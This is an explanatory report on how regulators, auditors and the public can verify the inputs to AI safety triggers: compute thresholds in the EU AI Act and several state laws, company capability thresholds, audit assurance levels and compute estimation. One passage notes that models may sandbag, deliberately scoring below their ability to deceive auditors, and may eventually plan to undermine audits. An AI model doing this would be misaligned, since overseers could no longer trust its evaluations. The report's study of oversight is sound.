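# How far outsiders can check the inputs to AI safety triggers

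## What AI safety triggers depend on, and who might check it

An AI safety trigger is a rule that requires some action once a stated quantity or finding, called the trigger's input, passes a stated level. Legislatures write triggers into statutes that cover the developers of the largest AI models, and the developers write their own into published commitments about handling dangerous capabilities. The required action can range from publishing a report to halting work on a model.

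Such a rule is attractive because it imposes extra duties only on developers whose models pass a set level, and spares those whose models can do little harm. But if the measurement comes out too low, or nobody makes it, the trigger has no effect, however dangerous the model may be. The developer usually makes the measurement. How far anyone else can confirm it varies a great deal with the kind of input, and also depends on who is checking.

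### Two triggers, from input to action

California's Senate Bill 53, in force as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a simple legal example of a trigger. Its input is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, sets the threshold at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

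Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad body of data, and another 3 × 10^25 on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Neither figure passes the threshold alone, but the statute counts their sum, 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is a "frontier model". Before or at release, the developer must publish a transparency report with the model's release date, intended uses, restrictions on use and a few similar details.

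Under a second test, a developer counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The developer must summarise its risk assessments and their results in the transparency report. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of its models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

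All of this can begin without anyone deciding whether the model is dangerous, and triggers of this type are designed that way. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article that supports them, treats training compute as a filter for picking out models for further scrutiny, and acknowledges that compute is not a precise indicator of how harmful a model may be.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical, for each type of danger it tracks. The research organisation METR quotes the definitions from Version 2 in its survey of such documents, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). High means capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and a model at that level needs adequate safeguards before release. Critical means capabilities that could well open a new kind of route to severe harm, one with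 "no ready precedent", and a model at that level needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI applied the Critical level for the first time. *Path to Astra* reports the company's conclusion that its model Astra, if it had suitable tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in a wide range of well-defended systems, with no human directing it step by step. OpenAI had earlier thought that Astra might reach this level, and ran further evaluations before deciding. The conclusion required OpenAI to adopt stronger safeguards. The input was a determination, which is a developer's formal conclusion that a model has or has not reached one of the developer's thresholds. Staff used test results to make it, but no single number was decisive, and they had to judge what the evidence showed.

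In August, Constantin (2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, so the levels and wording in Version 2 may also change.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

Outsiders get most of what they know about company triggers from two kinds of document, safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework states in advance which capabilities the developer watches for, at what level it will act, and what it will then do. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, by METR's count, and nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds. A system card comes out with a particular model and reports how the developer applied the framework to it, with test results and the developer's determinations. Each document is of limited use without the other, since a test result means little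 to a reader who doesn't know what level it was supposed to stay under.

Frameworks and system cards both began as voluntary publications. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework, and it accepts a system card as a transparency report if it contains the required information. A developer may redact either document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted material for five years.

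The compute figure only decides whether a developer falls under the law. Once it does, the law requires the developer to define and assess capability thresholds of its own choosing. New York even penalises large developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks. A statute that uses a numerical threshold to decide who is covered can therefore end up enforcing company rules that depend on much less clear-cut inputs.

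### Four kinds of input

Laws usually use training compute as the input. Article 51 of the EU AI Act, reprinted in Holistic AI's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). The model is then classed as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, though the developer may contest the presumption. This threshold is a tenth of California's, and the imaginary model above would have passed it during pre-training.

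The two American states that followed California copied its figures. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, whose amended text became law in March 2026, uses the same 10^26 compute test and $500 million revenue test. So does Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its substantive duties don't begin until 2028. Revenue is also an input, but it is an ordinary accounting figure unrelated to what a model can do.

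Benchmark scores, the results of standard tests, are a natural candidate for triggers because they are numbers. Article 51 lists benchmarks among the tools for deciding whether a model has high impact capabilities, separately from the compute presumption. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the other companies.

In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a more ambitious scheme in which all the leading developers would share capability thresholds. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* recommends basing the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with lower values meaning better prediction. OpenAI also published its own perplexity figures over time. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και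 δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing the news site TechCrunch, noted that these figures come from OpenAI's internal code and that third parties cannot verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

Uplift is how much better or faster people do a task with a model than without it. Triggers for biological and chemical weapons are often based on uplift, because the concern is what a person could do with a model's help. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High level in this area if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta also defines its high and moderate risk thresholds by the uplift a model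 provides towards a threat scenario.

Anthropic's triggers have changed more than most. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which METR quotes, had one weapons threshold for significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds and a higher one for substantial uplift to moderately resourced state programmes. The company has since replaced that version, and its weapons thresholds are now CB-1, for known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. A separate test for AI research and development has its threshold at a twofold acceleration of progress, which is also uplift of a sort, to the developer's own research.

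The remaining kind of input is expert judgment, which enters most of the company triggers. Words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" have no unit, so someone has to decide whether the evidence meets them. Microsoft argues that qualitative thresholds offer flexibility while the science of risk assessment is young. Legal triggers can also rely on judgment. Under Article 51, the European Commission may decide to classify a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, even if the model's compute is below the threshold.

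| Trigger | Main input | Level |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Training compute, then revenue | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million a year |
| xAI and Magic frameworks | Benchmark scores | Quantitative thresholds of each company's choosing |
| OpenAI, High (biological and chemical) | Uplift | Meaningful help to a novice with a known threat, against 2021 tools |
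| OpenAI, Critical (cybersecurity) | Expert judgment of test evidence | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems unguided |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Uplift and expert judgment | Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Expert judgment | Significant help with novel chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic, AI research and development | Internal productivity evidence | Twofold acceleration of progress |

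### Who the outsiders are

An outsider is anyone who checks from outside the developer, such as a regulator, an auditor or a member of the public. These groups start from very different positions.

A regulator can compel developers to disclose information. In New York, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, and an office within the Department of Financial Services decides what information the statement must contain. The attorney general may seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Still, the power to demand documents does not by itself give a regulator independent measurements, and much of what regulators receive under these laws is the developer's own account. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, receives summaries that developers write of assessments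 they ran or commissioned.

An auditor or evaluator works by agreement with the developer and normally sees what the contract allows. Illinois law strengthens the auditor's position from 2028, when a large developer must hire an independent third party every year, give it all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, and pay it a fee that doesn't depend on the results. The developer may still restrict note-taking and copying, or require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises. The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the statute's framework and reporting duties. It can therefore find out whether the developer ran the assessments that its framework promises, but the Act does not require the auditor to rerun them.

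The public has no legal power or contract with which to demand information from developers. It can read the frameworks and system cards, and anyone with access can test the released product, though usually with the developer's safeguards switched on. Illinois helps a little by requiring machine-readable summaries of risk assessments. But the incident reports and assessments of internal use that developers send to the authorities are exempt from public records requests in all three states.

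Sources disagree even on how many models have passed the 10^26 level, which shows how little outside checking can amount to. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's briefing, puts the number at a handful and cites projections of about 30 by 2027. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, an undated explainer from the research institute, puts it at none, with the level several orders of magnitude above current models. The passage of time does not explain the difference. SB 53, the California law, was enacted only in September 2025, and a hundredfold gap takes about three years to close even at the four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute that *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports for the years up to 2024.

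The two cannot both be right, and a reader may not be able to look up which one is. None of the three states requires a transparency report to include training compute, so a developer need not publish the quantity that brings it under the law.

### Why outside confirmation matters

For most of these triggers, the company that measures and reports the input also bears the burden if the trigger fires, so it has a reason to prefer a low reading. That burden can be considerable. Constantin put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent, and OpenAI described its pause in training and evaluating its most capable models in September 2026 as "a real competitive cost".

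A developer can get a measurement that is too low without lying. Its team might stop testing once a model has scored comfortably below the trigger level, or a panel might interpret ambiguous evidence optimistically. The state laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption is sensible, since nobody would publish much without it, but it means the ban doesn't protect against honest measurements that happen to be too low.

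None of this proves that developers under-report. OpenAI placed Astra at its own highest level and accepted the duties that came with it, which is some evidence that developers don't always under-report. But the designation also advertises how capable the model is, which weakens that evidence. Outsiders can't tell whether a low reading is honest or merely convenient unless someone other than the developer has access to the input.

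Competitors also have a stake in this. In the same proposal, OpenAI complained of making consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories worked to comparable standards. If a careful developer cannot tell whether its rivals' reported inputs are sound, it has to weigh every burdensome precaution against the possibility that its rivals are not taking it.

California's SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions that decide which models and developers the law covers. The department must consider "external verifiability", with the aim of definitions that parties other than the developer can verify. It must also consider four other factors, including simplicity and consistency with federal and international thresholds, and the statute does not rank the five.

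## What it means for an outsider to check an input

An input is checkable to the extent that someone other than the developer can confirm its value without relying on the developer's word. That depends on five things: who can check, what access they need, how large the error is compared with the distance to the threshold, whether the check comes before the decision it should govern, and whether it still works if the developer tries to deceive the checker.

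### The five questions

An outsider needs both permission and skill to check an input. A regulator may have the legal power to demand a developer's training records but no staff who can interpret them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that specialised non-profits and government institutes together have only a few hundred full-time staff who evaluate the safety of the most capable models. If only one such body can check an input, everyone else has to trust that body. That is usually better than trusting the developer, but it doesn't let the public confirm the input for itself.

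The access an outsider needs depends on the input being checked. Evaluators with black-box access can send a model questions and read its answers, much as an ordinary user does. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Black-box access is enough to rerun many benchmarks, but it is little help in confirming training compute. For that, an outsider needs records of which chips ran and for how long. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators at the start of 2026 had only the access that ordinary users have.

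Measurement error matters when it could put the true value on the other side of the threshold. The European Commission tolerates a 30 per cent error in estimates of training compute. If a developer estimates 5 × 10^24 FLOP, an error of that size still leaves the model well below the EU threshold of 10^25, so a rough check is good enough. If the estimate is 8 × 10^24, the same error could put the true figure at 1.04 × 10^25, so an outsider needs a check more precise than the estimate to tell whether the trigger should fire.

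When capability tests are wrong, they tend to underestimate what a model can do. A tester who finds nothing dangerous may not have tried hard enough, or may have used a poor harness, the software that gives the model tools and memory during a test. The worst behaviour testers find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. An outsider who repeats the test with the same weak methods will make the same error.

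A check can also come too late. OpenAI's Critical level requires safeguards during development, so a check at release would come after the decision it was meant to inform. Even checking before release is hard, since Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch. The yearly audits that Illinois will require may deter developers from breaking their own rules, but by the time an audit finds a violation, the model may have been in use for months. Findings can also become outdated within days if a developer gives the model a new tool or relaxes a filter.

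Many checks rely on the developer being honest. An auditor who recalculates training compute from the developer's logs will catch arithmetic errors but not forged logs, and developers have some reason to prefer a low figure. The model may also deceive auditors by deliberately scoring below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought models were at least a few months away from very sophisticated plans to undermine an audit. They expected that auditors would eventually need methods that could rule out deception by people or machines.

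### Measurable, reproducible, relevant

Three other properties are easy to mistake for checkability. An input is measurable if a number exists for it, reproducible if repeating the measurement gives the same number, and relevant if it tracks the danger the trigger should catch.

A developer might ask its engineers one Friday how many hours its model saved them that week, and get an average answer of 6.2. That figure is a measurement, but the engineers might answer differently the following Friday, no outsider can tell how accurate their guesses were, and the figure has little to do with whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

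An input must be measurable to be reproducible, because reproducing it means getting the same number again, but it can be reproducible without being relevant or checkable. A developer might put the same thousand private chemistry questions to its model five times and get 71 per cent each time. Outsiders who don't have the questions can't confirm the score. If the answers are in any school textbook, the score also shows very little about chemical weapons. Researchers call the match between a test and what it is supposed to measure construct validity, and an auditor can confirm a score exactly without learning whether the test has that validity.

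Few inputs are more relevant than whether a terrorist group that failed to make a pathogen on its own would succeed with a model's help, because that is the danger itself. But this input has no numerical measure, nobody can safely repeat the attempt, and an outsider could confirm the answer only after a disaster.

An input can be checkable without being a measurement or a sign that a developer is careful. For example, anyone with a web browser can see whether a developer has published a safety framework, but this is only a yes-or-no fact, and a reckless developer can publish a framework as easily as a careful one.

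The distinctions matter most when a proposal includes an impressive number. For example, OpenAI can presumably reproduce its perplexity figures, but outsiders can't check them while the code behind them stays inside the company.

### What insiders observe and what a court can verify

Economists who study contracts ran into a similar problem decades ago. They call a fact observable if the parties to a contract can see it, and verifiable if a court or another third party could also establish it. Suppose a publisher agrees to pay a translator $10,000 for a good translation and $6,000 for a poor one. The translation is poor, and both can tell when they read it. But the translator has $4,000 to gain by insisting that it is good, and a judge who doesn't know the language can't tell who is right. The quality clause is therefore of little use. The parties may do better to tie payment to something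 a judge can establish, such as the delivery date, even though they care about it less.

In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, Moore and Hart (1988) argue that real contracts have gaps partly because the parties may be unable to describe the possible states of the world in enough detail for a court to verify later which one occurred. The parties can make up for this to some extent by agreeing in advance on a procedure for revising the terms as they learn more about costs and benefits.

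Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole doubted that unverifiable facts need to limit contracts this much. If both parties know the truth, a contract can require each to report it separately and penalise both if the reports differ. Each then does best to tell the truth as long as it expects the other to, and the court learns something it could not have observed. But the penalty hurts both parties, so once their reports differ, they may agree to waive it, and if they expect to waive it, the threat deters them much less. Maskin and Tirole also object, in *Unforeseen contingencies and incomplete contracts*, that most papers in the field assume simple contracts instead of deriving them from more basic premises. Hart and Moore (1998), in *Foundations of incomplete contracts*, replied with a model intended to give the theory the rigorous foundation its critics found missing.

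People inside a laboratory can observe a danger that outsiders cannot verify. In a hypothetical laboratory, all forty people who work on a model know that it could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. Over months, they have watched it correct their own biologists on one step after another. None of them has seen it guide anyone through the whole process, because a full demonstration would itself be a catastrophe. The model's benchmark scores fall just short of the developer's threshold. A regulator with every legal power would find those scores, some worried messages and forty opinions, and the company could reply that the model passed its tests and that experts often worry.

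The regulator is in one respect worse off than the judge in the translation case, because everyone at the laboratory who knows the truth may lose by revealing it. They may own shares in the company or want to keep their jobs, whereas the publisher in the translation case gains if the truth comes out. A regulator could question them separately, but that works best if they can't count on each other's silence. Brundage and colleagues suggest protected channels and bounties for whistleblowers, which would give at least one insider a reason to speak. Testimony is most useful when it leads the regulator to a log or document that settles the matter.

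A developer can also turn some of its staff's observations into evidence that others can use by recording, before testing, which results would count as dangerous. A regulator can then compare the results with that record instead of weighing opinions. Brundage and colleagues recommend the same practice, known as pre-registration, for audits.

### Accuracy and completeness

Outsiders check the accuracy of a declared value, such as a compute figure, by comparing it with the records behind it. Checking completeness, meaning that the developer has left nothing out, is harder because outsiders have no list of what is missing.

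Take the imaginary model that exceeded California's threshold only when its pre-training and later training were added together. If its developer declared only the pre-training, an auditor could confirm that figure exactly, and the model would still appear to be under the threshold.

Other inputs can also be accurate but incomplete. A developer might run six benchmarks and publish only the four with reassuring scores, or complete a sound uplift trial and never mention an earlier pilot that went badly. It might also give auditors its best-controlled product while its own staff use a research model with fewer safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call this last error portfolio blindness. The auditors' finding is true of the product, but it misleads anyone who applies it to the whole company.

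To check completeness, an auditor needs evidence that something does not exist. One source is compute accounting, the tracking of all the work that a developer's chips do. If the chips could have performed at most 10^27 operations in three months, and reliable records account for 9.6 × 10^26, then only 4 × 10^25 operations remain. A training run that the developer failed to report could not have reached 10^26 operations on those chips in that time. This reasoning fails if the developer has other chips that the auditor doesn't know about. Compute accounting also can't detect unreported actions that use hardly any compute, such as switching off a safety feature or carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

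### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve and how much the auditor had to assume. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations would have a larger role if developers adopted the proposal. The scale is still useful because it makes auditors state their assumptions.

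| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests one system for a few weeks to a few months, mostly with black-box access, and reads some internal documents | Most of what the company states | Undisclosed systems and runs; capabilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Works for months with grey-box access, reruns a sample of internal tests, interviews staff and confirms that the tested model is the one in use | That the sampled areas are representative and the company is not actively deceiving | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed runs; sophisticated fraud |
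| AAL-3, high | Monitors the company for years with white-box access and compute accounting | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Monitors continuously, with tamper-evident logs, tests of the chips themselves and unannounced inspections | That the designers of the checks have foreseen the ways around them | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

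The authors recommend AAL-1 now as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. They regard METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as one of the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. An AAL-2 auditor reruns some of the company's tests, which the Illinois law will not require.

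Neither of the recommended levels can rule out an undeclared training run. This is awkward for laws that set an exact threshold for training compute, because these audits cannot fully confirm the figure that developers compare with it. An AAL-2 auditor can compare a declared figure with the company's records of how it allocated its compute, but has to assume that the records are complete. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to be able to rule out undisclosed runs above an agreed size only at AAL-3.

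They call AAL-3 at least very difficult today, and AAL-4 infeasible, for three connected reasons. The first is the difficulty of establishing completeness. The second is that a developer can change a system almost instantly, so an auditor has to detect changes continuously instead of inspecting the company once a year. The third is that transparency conflicts with security, since the information that would convince an outsider is often what the company most needs to protect.

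Technology may ease that conflict, but it is immature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a way to test a model without either side revealing its secrets to the other, but only on small systems outside commercial use. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement about data without revealing the data, still need too much computation to be practical at scale. The authors suggest that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment begins soon. These dates are better read as targets than as forecasts, because so much would have to go right to meet them.

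### Claims too vague to verify

More access cannot make a vague claim verifiable. Brundage and colleagues distinguish measuring or describing a system from verifying a claim, which means confirming whether a specific statement is true. An outsider who tests how well a model writes malicious software is assessing the system. If the outsider instead confirms that a developer's published score of 62 per cent came from the model it released, that is verification. (An auditor may verify a claim in this sense on confidential evidence that no court will ever see.)

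Most outside work so far has been assessment. The paper attributes this partly to the companies, which have made few claims specific enough to verify. Safety frameworks often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk, and claims about how well safeguards work are often vague. An auditor can test the claim that a particular version of a model refused 970 of 1,000 requests in a named test set, and may find that it is false. If the developer says only that its safeguards are "robust", it can answer almost any bad result by saying it meant robust in some other respect.

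Some triggers depend on judgments that an outsider can't verify as facts. An auditor with every log and document could verify that OpenAI ran its tests for the High biological and chemical level and reported the results correctly. But the auditor could only form its own judgment about whether the model's help to a novice was "meaningful", and that judgment might differ from OpenAI's without either of them being wrong about a fact.

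Specific claims are not automatically better, because a company can choose ones that are easy to satisfy. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that claims only to have thought about safety before deployment. An auditor might well confirm this without making anyone safer. They therefore want auditors to judge companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own claims, and they accept that this takes professional judgment. One way to test such judgments is to give several auditors the same evidence and compare their conclusions. Agreement would suggest that the standard is reasonably clear, although auditors with the same training and assumptions could also make the same mistake.

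## Training compute: formulas, cloud records and undeclared runs

Training compute is a count of operations, which leaves little room for opinion and makes it look the easiest of the four kinds of input to check. Developers estimate the total from other quantities, such as how many chips they used and for how long, so an outsider who wants to confirm the total has to confirm those quantities.

### Two ways to estimate the total

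An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explains how developers can estimate training compute under the EU AI Act. The Commission published the guidelines about two weeks before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The guidelines do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

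The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran, in seconds, and H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the run achieved. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates compute for each period separately and adds the results.

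Ordinary business records show the number of chips and the running time, and the manufacturer's data sheet gives the peak speed. Utilisation is harder to determine. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that language model training runs typically achieve between 20 and 60 per cent of peak speed. An outsider who knows everything except the utilisation can therefore only place the total compute within a threefold range.

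Estimates based on peak speed can also be wrong because peak speed depends on the number format. A chip is typically about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. A developer that trained in the 8-bit format but entered the 16-bit speed would report about half the true total.

The architecture-based method ignores the chips and starts from the model:

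C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The model performs about two operations per parameter to process one token. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

This formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so Erben and colleagues count only the parameters that are active at each step. The formula also omits some computation that grows with the length of the text, but this seldom matters much. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 per cent.

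Developers may use either method or another one. The Commission asks only that they document their assumptions and the uncertainty, and that the result be, in their best judgment, accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported estimate. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method for regulation, partly because chip counts and running times are less commercially sensitive than a model's design and dataset size.

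### What the total includes

The EU threshold applies to cumulative training compute. The Commission wants developers to count all computation that contributed to a model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

| Work | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data (material written by a model) that stays private, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
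| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation, where a new model learns to imitate an existing one | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Evaluations, exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
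| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

These rules can decide whether a model passes the threshold. Suppose a training run takes 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Before the run, the developer used a model with 100 billion parameters to generate 10 trillion tokens of training data, then kept the best tenth. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating the data took another 0.2 × 10^25 FLOP, all of which counts, including the compute spent on discarded tokens. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is above the EU threshold, but an outsider who examined only the training run would put the model below it. If the developer then published the tokens it had kept, it could argue that it no longer had to count the compute used to generate them.

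Erben and colleagues had recommended leaving general-purpose synthetic data out of the compute count. An auditor can hardly tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone which model wrote it or how many drafts the developer threw away. If the developer bought the text from another company's model, it doesn't control the chips that produced it. However, a recital in the Act says to count synthetic data generation, and the Commission followed it, except for public data. Its rule counts more of what went into a model but is harder to check.

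The exceptions also make a declaration hard to check against a data centre's records, which do not separate the training run from excluded work such as evaluations and failed experiments. An honest developer's chips will usually have done more work than the developer declares, so a surplus in the records does not by itself show that the declaration is false.

### An invented run near the EU threshold

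Imagine a developer that trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. It uses 10,000 chips for 40 days, or 3,456,000 seconds. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, the figure the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100, and the run achieves 40 per cent utilisation. The hardware-based method gives:

10,000 × 3,456,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 1.37 × 10^25 FLOP

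The model's training compute is over the EU threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. But the developer reports a utilisation of 28 per cent, which puts the calculated total just under it, at 0.96 × 10^25. An outsider who checked the number of chips, the dates and the data sheet would find all three correct.

If the Commission now asks for the number of parameters and tokens, and the developer answers truthfully, the architecture-based method gives a compute total on the other side of the threshold.

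| Calculation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Hardware-based, true utilisation of 40% | 1.37 × 10^25 |
| Hardware-based, reported utilisation of 28% | 0.96 × 10^25 |
| Architecture-based | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Top of the 30% margin around the reported figure | 1.24 × 10^25 |

Training that model on 20 trillion tokens in 40 days would have required the chips to run at about 35 per cent utilisation, not 28. The Commission would have good reason to be suspicious of the error, which also spares the developer a set of legal duties.

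Still, the gap doesn't prove that the developer lied. The architecture-based figure is just inside the permitted margin. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree but can differ by up to a factor of two when the estimator has to guess some of the inputs, and here they differ by only a quarter. The true total is outside the margin, but the Commission has only the two estimates, 0.96 and 1.2, which are compatible with each other. Because the margin depends on the developer's best judgment, the Commission might have to show that the developer didn't believe its own number.

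The developer could also say that most of the difference has an innocent explanation. To save memory, engineers often let the chips discard intermediate results and calculate them again later, and the Commission doesn't count the repeated calculations. If the chips repeated the whole first pass through the model for every token, they would perform eight operations per parameter, of which only six count. A monitor showing 40 per cent utilisation would then correspond to 30 per cent for the Commission's purposes. The Commission would need the training code or detailed logs to refute this explanation.

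The developer could close the gap between the two estimates by also understating its training data. If it claimed to have used 16 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, the architecture-based method would give the same false figure, 0.96 × 10^25.

### Checks on a declared figure

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both estimates so that the Commission can compare them. This would take little extra work, since the Act already requires developers to document their training compute, training time, model design and energy consumption, and the Commission can demand these documents. From 2 August 2026 it can also fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But Erben and colleagues regard a gap between the estimates as implausible only when it exceeds a factor of ten, so the comparison is unlikely to expose a developer that understates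 its total by a third. They also accept that it cannot detect fraud, because the developer supplies every number.

Someone other than the developer, such as the electricity supplier, may also have measured the energy used. If each of the 10,000 chips drew 700 watts, they would use about 6.7 million kilowatt-hours in 40 days. A bill for twice as much would suggest that the developer had left out half its chips or half its running time. In the invented case, though, the developer gives the correct number of chips and running time but a false figure for utilisation, and power consumption is a poor guide to utilisation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, that a chip's power draw depends on the type of operation, the temperature, the clock speed and how much data the chip moves, as well as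 on how many operations it performs.

Cloud providers offer evidence independent of the developer. Many developers rent their chips from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which record each customer's use for billing. A customer that holds tens of thousands of closely connected chips for weeks is probably training a large model. The provider can estimate the most computation the customer could have done by multiplying the chips' combined speed by the time and an assumed utilisation.

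For the invented run, these billing records would confirm the use of 10,000 chips for 40 days. If utilisation was between 20 and 60 per cent, the total would be between 0.68 × 10^25 and 2.05 × 10^25, so the run could be above or below the threshold. Data on the traffic within and between chips would narrow the range. Erben and colleagues say providers already collect much of what they would need, and think the technical side is feasible.

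Checking compute against cloud records is weakest when the developer is its own cloud provider. Google both trains models and runs Google Cloud, so its cloud records are no more independent than its other records. A developer that rents computing could also split a training run between providers, using one for the first 20 days and another for the next 20. At 40 per cent utilisation, each provider would see only 0.68 × 10^25 FLOP, and calculating the total would require knowing about both contracts.

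The legal obstacles are larger. Erben and colleagues estimate that around 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would have to enforce EU law abroad or rely on foreign governments. (This count does not reflect the size of each data centre, so the share of AI chips outside Europe could be quite different.) It is also unclear whether the Act gives the Commission access to cloud providers' data, and providers may object that their customers expect confidentiality. As a fallback, Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary scheme in which a developer asks its provider for the records and submits them as proof. Honest developers might welcome this, but it would presumably miss any developer with something to hide, since that developer would not ask for its records.

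The timing of notification gives the Commission another way to test a declared figure. A developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. Erben and colleagues argue that developers know this shortly before the main training run starts, once they have settled the design and committed the chips. They want the notification to include the planned number of chips, the expected utilisation and the shortest and longest likely duration. A developer that planned for 40 per cent utilisation and later reported 28 per cent would then have to explain the drop. This check works less well if a developer trains a model continuously, because there is no single moment when it commits to a run. A developer that intends to report a figure below the threshold will not send a notification at all.

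### Looking for undeclared runs

When a developer doesn't declare a training run, the Commission has no reported compute figure to check against other evidence. It has to start with the people who could have carried out such a run, or with a model whose origin seems suspicious.

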